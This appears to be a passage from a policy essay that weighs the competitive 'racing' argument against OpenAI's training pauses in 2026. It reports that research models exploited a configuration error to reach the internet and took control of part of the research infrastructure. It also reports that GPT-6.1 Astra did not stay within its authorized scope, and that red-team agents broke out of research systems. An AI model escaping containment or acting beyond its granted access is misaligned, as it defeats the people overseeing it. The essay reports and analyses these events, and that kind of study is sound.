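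In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases. It also said it now believes the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

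OpenAI says these decisions brought significant costs and delays to its research, and eWeek reports that the extra monitoring increases computing overhead during development by 20 per cent. A leading company still stopped valuable work while its rivals were free to continue, which counts against the strongest version of the racing argument, that competition always overrides caution.

OpenAI's two training pauses count much less against the more careful version of the argument, in which competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, so their caution comes late or is brief. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for that long and stay in front, but a company one week ahead could not. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it thought its lead was. The pauses also served OpenAI's own interests, since agents had taken control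 of part of its research infrastructure and another breach could have driven away customers or brought tougher regulation.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence because OpenAI did it before the model reached the public. The evidence would be stronger still if a rival released a comparable model and OpenAI continued to wait. Restarting evaluations on 7 July, the day after the rebuild, suggests the opposite. But that may have been an honest mistake about whether the problem was solved, and a company with no competitors could have made it too.

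How a company uses a pause affects the strength of the objection that a pause by one careful company only helps less careful ones catch up. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before training resumed. The exercise also uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version, which competitors that never paused can also install.

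Competitors can't copy the willingness to stop as easily. OpenAI decided when to pause, what it had to fix and when it was safe to resume, and it could decide differently the next time a rival is close behind. The regulation that the 2023 overview recommended would require a company with a small lead to stop under the same conditions as one with a large lead.
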